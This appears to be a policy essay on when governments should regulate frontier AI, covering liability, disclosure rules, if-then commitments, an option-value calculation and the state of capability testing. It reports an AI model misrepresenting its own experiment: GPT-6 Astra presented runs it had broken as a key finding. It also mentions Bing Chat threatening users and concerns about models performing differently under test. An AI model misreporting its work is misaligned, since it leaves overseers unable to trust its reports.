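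This shows that custom doesn't bind a court, but two details make the case less reassuring for AI. First, Hand could point to a better precaution that was plainly available, because radios were cheap and worked well, and one line had already equipped its tugs with them. Someone suing an AI developer would have to do the same, which is difficult if every developer uses the same weak test and nobody has built a better one. Second, the ruling came four years after the barges sank.

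An early statute wouldn't necessarily keep existing practice from hardening. Courts would probably have looked to industry custom to decide what SB 1047 meant by "reasonable care". A statute that requires something specific, such as access for outside testers, depends much less on what other companies do.

Custom can also protect the public by setting a minimum standard, if the practice was good when it hardened. Suppose four of five developers allow a model ten attempts at each practice network and the fifth allows only one. The fifth looks careless, and a plaintiff can cite its four rivals as proof that a better test was practical. But if all five allow only one attempt, custom protects the developers instead.

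Civil aviation and nuclear power suggest that this can happen. Parson credits their safety records to precautions that operators built into equipment, procedures and training, often without a complete understanding of the risks. Both industries had few operators or highly standardised designs, the operators were technically competent, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Frontier AI also has few developers, and they are technically strong, but many people in the industry and in government have opposed strict control.

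### Whether waiting produces balanced evidence

The argument for waiting depends on evidence improving with time. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will, because the people who produce the evidence have reasons to study and publish some things and not others.

One problem is selective disclosure. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. The threats themselves were harmless, but other developers might have learned from one. Casper and colleagues think Microsoft kept quiet because publishing was not in its public relations interest.

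Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. Openly hateful statements about a group are fairly easy to check for, and developers have largely trained models not to make them. Subtler prejudice in how models describe people is harder to detect, and it has persisted. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, mostly measured a model's general capability. A developer could improve its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, which might be more dangerous.

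Casper and colleagues also point to researchers' ties to industry, citing a study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them. Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 article has seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A note was later added to the article acknowledging that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. The undisclosed interests are a good reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't make its arguments wrong.

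More evidence won't necessarily help if the evidence is skewed. Suppose researchers at AI companies obtain 50 worrying results and 50 reassuring ones in a year, and the companies publish 10 of the first and 40 of the second. Only 20% of the results outsiders see are worrying, compared with 50% of those the researchers obtained. After two years at the same rates, outsiders have twice as many results, but the share is still 20%. Waiting corrects the skew only if somebody changes what companies have to study or disclose.

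The evidence isn't always skewed towards reassurance, however. Anthropic itself drew attention to the dangers of Mythos, and a developer can gain from advertising how powerful its model is. A legislator who knows the evidence is biased may still not know in which direction, or by how much. This uncertainty is a reason to want better evidence from independent sources, but it doesn't show that the hidden risks are large.

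### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation have often used calls for more evidence to buy time. They cite histories of the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies funded doubtful science and then pointed to the resulting doubt as a reason not to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

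Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, to show how little the language has changed. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, partly because of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

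The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence about AI. Companies that face costly rules have a motive to ask for more proof whether or not the danger is real. If they are equally likely to ask in either case, a legislator can't infer anything about the danger from the request. The examples also include only dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test would include false alarms, where an industry was right to ask for more evidence.

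The evidence was also stronger in the smoking case. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for proof that largely existed. In 2024, nobody had comparable evidence that an AI model could cause mass casualties. The comparison would fit better if developers kept asking for more proof after independent researchers had repeatedly found the same danger.

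When someone calls for more evidence, the history does justify asking who will collect it and who will pay for it. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictive rules, though not rules that require developers to test and report.

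## The case for requiring information now and setting limits later

Governments may not have to choose between acting and waiting if some rules produce the evidence that others need. *Radical Optionality*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk at Harvard, describes the two usual responses to uncertainty about AI as "do nothing" and "regulate today". Researchers who reject both want governments to require information from companies now and decide on limits once they have it.

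### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues call a rule substantive if it limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and a process rule if it limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A law against releasing any model that can break into hospital networks would be substantive. A process rule could instead require developers to test for that ability and report the result, but still let them release the model.

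A poor test does less damage under the reporting law. The developer might publish a misleading score, but if it also had to publish its method, other researchers could find the fault and build a better test. The EU used similar reasoning in its chemicals law, REACH, which requires firms to supply safety data on their substances.

The distinction between requiring information and setting limits is not always clear. A requirement to get an independent audit before each release concerns only process, but it can delay a release for months if there are few auditors. Illinois will fine large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that has promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model may be legally required to do so.

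Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for process rules. They also checked which of seven jurisdictions had met each one by February 2025.

| Group | Objective | Met in full | Met in part | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | None | Brazil and China (in part) |
| Documentation | Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | None | US (in part) |
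| Documentation | Intended uses and basic facts | EU | China, South Korea | Brazil (in part) |
| Documentation | Developer's own risk assessment | EU, South Korea | China | Brazil |
| Documentation | Independent risk assessment | None | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| Documentation | Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea | Brazil (in part) |
| Documentation | Monitoring after release | EU | None | None |
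| Documentation | Security measures | EU | China | None |
| Documentation | Computing resources | None | EU | US (in part) |
| Documentation | Shutdown procedures | None | EU | Brazil |
| Accountability | Access to the documents for regulators and the public | None | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| Accountability | Comparison of developers' documents in court | None | None | None |
| Risk-mitigation practices | Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea | None |
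| Risk-mitigation practices | Whistleblower protection | China, EU | None | None |
| Risk-mitigation practices | Incident reporting | EU | None | Brazil |

The EU was well ahead, having fully met nine objectives and partly met five. Canada, the UK and the US had met only the first objective. However, the count includes laws that had passed but not yet taken effect, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only that August. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, which matter a great deal if the evidence companies publish is skewed. The US entries predate the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

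Casper and colleagues expect documentation to change how companies behave as well as what outsiders know. To show why companies avoid putting dangers in writing, they cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost after its staff had discussed risks in documents the other side could obtain. If the law requires companies to document risks, they can no longer protect themselves by writing nothing down. And if courts can compare a company's record with those of rival developers, a thin one looks careless, as long as at least one rival has kept a proper record.

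Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that 15 objectives are too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list, such as risk assessments. This eases the concern about burden, but it also means that the rules would produce less new information than a list of 15 objectives suggests. Much of the gain would come from covering companies that have made no such commitments and from preventing those that have from abandoning them.

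### What outsiders cannot see

In the California report, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that the state adopt policies that generate evidence. They cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for steps to reduce risks, and 15% for what happens once people use the models.

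A developer can disclose only what it knows, so Bommasani and colleagues also want independent testing. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. They also come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. But companies' terms of service often forbid such testing, and a tester who finds a flaw may lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. It would place very little burden on developers, and legislators wouldn't first have to decide which tests are good.

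The California report also recommends that developers report harmful incidents and that users be able to report them too. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad definitions in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. They acknowledge that many people don't report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Incident reports also arrive after the event, which is a serious limitation if the worry is a single catastrophe. Reports of near misses, which aviation regulators collect in confidence, would be more useful for preventing one.

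### Building a regulator in advance

Information is of little use to a government that has nobody to interpret it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They want to preserve option value, the benefit of putting off a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. The "radical" part is that they would have governments spend almost without limit on preparing. They make four assumptions:

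- There is a real chance that, within ten years, someone will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

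The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, that preparation takes time. If a government could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month, it could wait for clear signs of danger. Winter and Bullock think it can't wait, because scarce experts take time to recruit and new powers take time to design. Events two months later gave them some support. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that when the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June, it used export-control powers not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. This shows that an unprepared government acts clumsily, but it doesn't show how long preparation would have taken.

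The fourth assumption can also count against the plan. Bullock allows that AI could have extremely serious security implications within two years. If a regulator takes four years to build, it would be only half finished by then. That would still be better than starting from nothing, but governments that expect that timetable have reason to adopt some limits before they feel ready.

Most of the proposed measures are modest. Developers would publish what they safely can and send more sensitive information to a government office. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Independent audits would follow. Employees could report serious dangers to a designated agency even if nobody had broken a law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation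 (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. CAISI now has roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. Governments would pay AI specialists more and might keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

Winter and Bullock would also let an agency decide which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature, which would have had to pass a new bill.

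Winter and Bullock expect critics to say that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that the powers to collect information and hire experts are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. This reply is convincing for most of their proposals, but less so for definitions, since an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend a law to more companies without a vote. They accept this loss of democratic control and would reduce it by limiting what legislators delegate. They also argue that an unprepared government is more likely to resort to drastic and undemocratic measures in a crisis.

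They worry more that a government might use control over AI against its opponents, so they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They largely agree with Ball's suggestion that private bodies should do at least as much of the governing as the state. But they say that someone must license those bodies, and that only a government can compel a company that refuses to take part.

### Safeguards that depend on a test

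A government can also decide now on a limit that takes effect only after a certain test result. Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise or rule that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer delays. People who disagree about how soon danger will come can still agree to this, because those who expect it soon think the safeguards will start soon, while those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little beyond testing.

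Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model would have to make sure that determined users reliably failed to get this advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model. Otherwise, the developer should not release the model or even keep a copy.

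The commitment is only as reliable as the test for X. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, with and without the model's help, but that is out of the question. Researchers could instead give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If the model does badly, it probably can't replace an expert adviser. If it does well, the developer learns much less, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work.

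A safety margin makes a test less likely to miss a capable model but more likely to trigger safeguards for a weaker one. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if a model breaks into more than 10 of 20 practice networks. A model with a true success rate of 60% should trigger them, but if the tasks are independent, it has a 24% chance of scoring 10 or lower. If the developer acts at 8 successes instead, the chance of missing this model falls to about 2%. But a model with a true rate of 30% would then trigger the safeguards 23% of the time, up from about 2%. A better test could make both mistakes less likely.

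### Rough commitments and what became of them

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI companies should publish rough commitments and revise them often, without waiting for better tests. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on the risk of a reactor accident, but he warns that AI could take decades to reach that standard. AI companies release imperfect products and improve them as they learn, and he argues that they should develop risk management the same way, alongside the products.

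Governments can't easily revise laws, because every amendment means another political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that require general practices, such as audits, and leave the details to companies. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts broad guidance on lawsuits over AI harms.

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence so far on how conditional commitments work. It adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar policies. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, but this doesn't prove the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results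 were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, separating the safeguards it would adopt on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version included a commitment to pause under some conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the redesign, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the original idea was based on an overestimate of how much the world would learn about the risks from capability tests.

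The old policy still led Anthropic to build better filters to block dangerous requests, and Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy of this kind. Anthropic could adopt those safeguards on suspicion alone. A pause of several years would have been a far greater burden, and neither the company nor its critics had a test that could show it was necessary. Conditional commitments can therefore work with immature tests when the safeguard is a fairly small burden. The rewrite also shows a weakness in Karnofsky's case for constant revision, since a company that is free to improve its commitments can also loosen them.

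### Whether disclosure becomes the ceiling

If a law requires only disclosure, that could be all companies ever have to do. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safety practices, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Tobacco is a cautionary example. The first US regulation of the industry, in 1966, made companies print one line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that the companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and that weak federal rules overrode states' efforts to go further.

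Their answer is to publish the information widely, so that journalists and researchers can use it, and to plan how to use it in later decisions. Bullock wants a federal agency that can set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and license auditors. Under the Illinois act, developers will pay the auditors they hire, and he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Bullock's remedy is stronger, because publicity gives a company little reason to improve a vague document if its customers don't mind.

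Disclosure requirements seem most likely to become the most that regulators can demand when another rule stops anyone from adding to them. Federal law did this for tobacco, and the draft Great American AI Act would do it for AI development. Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good as written, partly because it could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely. He and Winter would let Congress override a state's disclosure law only if Congress replaces it with a federal one. Illinois faced no rule against adding requirements, and it went further than California by requiring audits.

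Disclosure also suits the industry. Winter and Bullock report that none of the companies covered by the Biden-era proposal objected to the basic idea of reporting, and that some leading companies have asked for audits. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, disclosed in 2024 that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. None of this makes the proposals wrong, and a law that companies accept is easier to pass, but it is a reason to check whether a law requires anything that companies would rather avoid. In the draft federal act, for example, whistleblower protection covers only employees who report a breach of federal law, so an employee who warned of a serious but legal danger would not be covered. Bullock calls the protection redundant because state laws already protect employees who report such breaches.

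### Who decides when limits begin

Winter and Bullock propose that governments set limits if it becomes clear that they are necessary, but they don't say what would make it clear. Writing in the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when that point has come. A reader replied that deciding when to use the option to set limits was the harder problem. The essay leaves the decision to "the appropriate authorities", supervised by elected officials. That is democratic, but opponents of limits can keep saying that the evidence isn't clear yet, just as they can under the argument for waiting.

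Conditional rules would settle the matter in advance if a test could decide it. Even the California report, which describes legal thresholds that use test results as promising, leaves open which tests are trustworthy enough.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 suggests a more workable trigger. Safeguards could begin when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low, even if nobody has shown that it is high. A legislature could write that trigger into law now for fairly cheap safeguards, such as filters and better security. The same trigger is harder to justify for a ban on release, because a model may go a long time without anyone showing that its risk is either low or high. More than nine months after Anthropic added its safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Somebody has to make a judgement in such cases, and the law could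 at least name that person and require a published decision by a fixed date. The government would then have to defend leaving a model unrestricted as well as restricting it.

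## When waiting pays: a worked calculation

Much of the disagreement about timing is about a few quantities, such as how likely the danger is, how good a later test will be, and what a rule costs now compared with later. Economists worked out how to combine quantities like these in the 1970s. Nobody has measured most of them for frontier AI, but a made-up example can show which ones matter most.

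### Where the idea of option value comes from

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between developing land and preserving it when development is irreversible and its consequences will become clearer with time. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a similar choice, whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

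The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it brings total benefits of 320, against 140 for clearing it late. If the forest proves less valuable, keeping it brings only 60, so the government should clear it. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in either case, and the option value is what it gains from being able to choose.

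In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see first whether the price of its product falls, and should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two approaches are formally equivalent. In both, being able to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

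It isn't obvious whether adopting an AI rule or delaying it is the irreversible choice. Option value favours waiting if the rule is hard to repeal, but favours acting early if AI causes permanent harm while the government waits. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict in pollution policy, where the sunk cost of a policy is a reason to start later and lasting damage is a reason to start earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that nobody can scale back and find that restraint now preserves the option of halting later.

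Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, likewise connect option value to precaution and identify when precaution is economically efficient. Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators should spend resources to preserve the option of preventing an irreversible harm, but warns that every choice can risk such harm. Whether option value favours delay therefore depends on what each choice would make impossible later.

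### An invented example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance (p = 0.2) that frontier models will become seriously dangerous. If they do and there is no rule, the harm is D = 100. A rule adopted now prevents all of that harm and costs K = 10, whether or not the models become dangerous.

The government could instead wait for a better test. If the danger is real, waiting causes harm d = 5 in the meantime, which can be read as a 5% chance that the full disaster happens before the test is ready. The test gives the right answer with probability q, and the government adopts the rule only if the result is positive.

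By that time the rule may cost more, because companies have built their testing and release schedules around other practices. The later cost is K′ = K(1 + e), where e measures entrenchment. If e = 0, the cost is unchanged, and if e = 1, it doubles.

With a 90% accurate test and no entrenchment, there are four possible outcomes:

| Is the danger real? | Test result | What happens | Chance | Cost |
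|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | Interim harm, then a late rule | 18% | 15 |
| Yes | Negative | Interim harm, then the full harm | 2% | 105 |
| No | Positive | An unnecessary rule | 8% | 10 |
| No | Negative | No rule and no harm | 72% | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its chance and adding up gives an expected cost of 5.6. The general formula is:

expected cost of waiting = p[d + qK′ + (1 − q)D] + (1 − p)(1 − q)K′

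Waiting for the test costs 5.6 on average, compared with 10 for acting now and 21 for never adopting a rule. The option value of waiting is therefore 4.4, the amount it saves compared with acting now, which is the best choice without the test. The saving comes from the 72% chance that the government avoids paying for a rule it doesn't need.

### When a weak test or entrenchment reverses the answer

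The next table shows how the expected cost of waiting depends on the test's accuracy, assuming the government makes the best use of the result. Acting now still costs 10.

| Accuracy of the later test | No entrenchment (e = 0) | Later rule costs twice as much (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Without entrenchment, the government should ignore a 60% accurate test, because following it would cost 13.4, while adopting the rule late regardless of the result would cost 11. But a government that was going to adopt the rule anyway would have done better to adopt it at the start. Waiting is worthwhile only if the test is at least about 73% accurate without entrenchment, or about 84% accurate if the later rule costs twice as much.

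Critics of delay therefore need to show not only that practice hardens, but also how much this raises the cost of a later rule. With a 90% accurate test, waiting is better until the later rule costs about 2.7 times as much as the early one. With an 80% accurate test, that threshold falls to about 1.56 times.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake, and missing a real danger is a much larger loss here than adopting an unnecessary rule. In the earlier example of 20 practice networks, starting safeguards at 8 successes instead of 11 cut the misses from 24% to about 2%, but raised false alarms from about 2% to 23%. With those error rates and no entrenchment, the loss from waiting would be about 7.5 with the higher threshold and 5.2 with the lower one, although the test is the same. A government could therefore get part of the benefit of a better test by choosing a more cautious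 threshold.

### If the government can repeal an early rule

So far, the example has assumed that none of the cost of an early rule can be recovered. Suppose instead that the government adopts the rule now and, if the later test is negative, repeals it and recovers half the cost. With a 90% accurate test, acting now then costs 8.3. This is almost the same as waiting when entrenchment doubles the cost of the later rule (8.2), but more than waiting without entrenchment (5.6).

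For acting now to match waiting without entrenchment, repeal would have to recover about 86% of the cost. If repeal recovered all of it, acting now would cost 4.6, less than waiting, because the early rule also prevents the interim harm. Rules that mainly require paperwork may come close to full recovery, since a company can stop writing reports when the duty ends. A developer that has cancelled a model or rebuilt its data centre to comply can't recover nearly as much.

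The case for repeal also depends on an accurate test. If the test were 60% accurate, a government that repealed the rule after every negative result would often remove a rule it needed, and its expected cost would be 15.2. Keeping the rule permanently would be better, at a cost of 10.

In *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, Spitzer and Talley (2014) study rules that regulators adopt provisionally and can later withdraw. They note that American courts have arguably discouraged financial regulators from counting the knowledge gained from such a rule as a benefit, and they find no principled basis for excluding that knowledge. An agency that leaves it out will undervalue early rules.

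### The four factual questions

The example leaves four things to find out about the real world:

1. **Does the accuracy of tests rise during a delay, and what makes it rise?** If researchers would improve the tests anyway, a government can simply wait. If companies improve them only when a law requires it, waiting may achieve very little. The records of AI testing since 2023 and of European chemicals regulation offer evidence on both possibilities.
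2. **How much more does a later rule cost?** Companies' behaviour before the EU's privacy law took effect is one guide. Another is how far recent AI laws have copied what developers were already doing.
3. **Can a government undo an early rule, and how much of the cost would it recover?** A legal power to repeal isn't enough if legislators never use it. The same applies to postponements, which may last longer than anyone planned.
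4. **How much harm happens in the meantime?** With a 90% accurate test and no entrenchment, acting now becomes cheaper once the interim harm passes 27, or a 27% chance of the full disaster. If the later rule costs twice as much, the limit is 14.

The first and last questions are connected, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the tests improve compared with how fast the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar result for climate policy. Waiting can be the best choice if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action. AI may be closer to the second case, at least for cyberattacks, since a competitor matched Mythos within weeks.

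### What the example leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is that a rule can itself improve the test. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original paper assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. That assumption is reasonable if independent scientists are studying a forest, but poor if AI companies hold most of the evidence and can choose what to publish.

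Suppose tests will become 90% accurate if the government requires companies to run them and report the results, but will otherwise stay at 60%. Without the requirement, the government's best choice is to adopt the full rule now, at a cost of 10. The requirement lets it delay the full rule, which lowers the expected cost to 5.6 plus the cost of reporting. Requiring reports is therefore worth up to 4.4, or up to 1.8 if the later rule costs twice as much. This supports requiring reports now and setting limits later, but only if the reports improve the tests.

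Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy that produces information in this way. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a restricted setting. It then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the system. They designed the policy for a regulator that disagrees with developers about the risk and can't observe what they believe.

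Other information comes only from ordinary use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn mainly from people using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual if society can learn about the risks over time. Both papers study how fast people should adopt AI, not when governments should regulate it, but Gans's result suggests that a ban on release could slow learning in a way that a duty to report accidents would not.

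The example also assumes that the government acts on a positive result. If it acted only half the time, because of lobbying or a deadlocked legislature, waiting for a 90% accurate test would cost 13.3 even without entrenchment. Waiting is worthwhile only if the government follows through at least 71% of the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator may lose the incentive to carry out its original policy as a technology grows. In the US, the White House responded quickly to the evidence from Mythos, but Congress was still considering competing bills months later.

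There is also more than one government deciding. A state that would suffer a tenth of the harm but bear the whole cost of the rule would lose 2.1 on average by never acting, and 10 by acting now. It would have no reason to adopt the rule, even though the rule would clearly be worthwhile for the country as a whole. Gollier and Treich's *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* gives a similar explanation of why governments are unlikely to adopt precautionary policies against global pollution. Each government may also prefer to let another go first and learn from its reports for free. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws anyway, so this incentive doesn't always stop states from acting.

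The hardest problem is that people disagree about p, the chance of danger, and so could agree on every other number and still disagree about when to act. With a 90% accurate test and no entrenchment, acting now has the lower expected cost once p passes about 39%. If the later rule costs twice as much, that threshold falls to about 26%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. At p = 0.75, the expected cost of waiting would be about 18 even without entrenchment. At p = 0.01, it would be only about 1.

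Even a government that plans for the worst case has to make at least a rough judgement about how likely the danger is. Gan takes a worst-case approach to a different unknown, how productive safety research is, by looking for guarantees that hold at every value the regulator can't rule out. In the example here, that approach favours acting now, because the rule costs 10 whatever happens, while waiting for a 90% accurate test costs 24 on average if the danger is real. But the same reasoning would justify a rule costing 10 against a danger with a one-in-a-million chance.

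## How far tests for dangerous capabilities have come since 2023

Waiting for better tests helps a government only if the tests catch up with the models. Since 2023, companies, nonprofits and government institutes have built much harder and more realistic tests, but models have improved so quickly that some of these tests became too easy in little more than a year.

Suppose a law lets a test result decide whether a company may release a model. The test then has to meet five requirements:

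- It measures the harm it stands for, or something closely tied to that harm.
- It gives much the same result when someone repeats it, and the testers know roughly how large the error is.
- It brings out the best performance the model is capable of.
- It stays hard enough for the models that companies release while the law is in force.
- It still works when the model or its developer has a reason to do well or badly.

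### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the best public evidence concerns the time horizon, a measure the nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It is a general measure of how much a model can do on its own, not a test for a particular danger.

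METR starts with software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours (and b is about 0.88). The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, so the model may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

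The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A score is useful to a regulator only if it predicts what a model can do outside the test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the models have different strengths despite their similar overall scores. Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics but trails Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

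Epoch also gave leading models the kind of work its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and marked the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met that standard. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, so a law that relied on it would have treated them alike, but on the real work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

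Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, find problems with the way people design and use benchmarks. Designers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones rather than models from people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark. Marking by hand catches mistakes that an automatic check could miss. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment for Epoch, it set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

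Epoch's results slightly understate the models' abilities because Epoch drops tasks the models have mastered. It removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Counting that task as a sixth category with full marks would have raised an average of 65% over the five remaining categories to about 71%.

The gap looks far larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the resulting time horizons, at an 80% success rate, as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which converts index scores into time horizons. But METR also found that models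 do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic checks.

So the tests probably overstate how useful models are at work, but they don't necessarily overstate danger and could even understate it. An employer needs complete and reliable work, and Epoch counts 65% as a failure. Someone attacking hospital networks may need only one break-in, can choose the targets that suit the model, and doesn't care if the code is untidy.

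### Trials with people

Tests for misuse should measure how much a person can do with the model. The most direct is an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to different kinds of help and compares their results.

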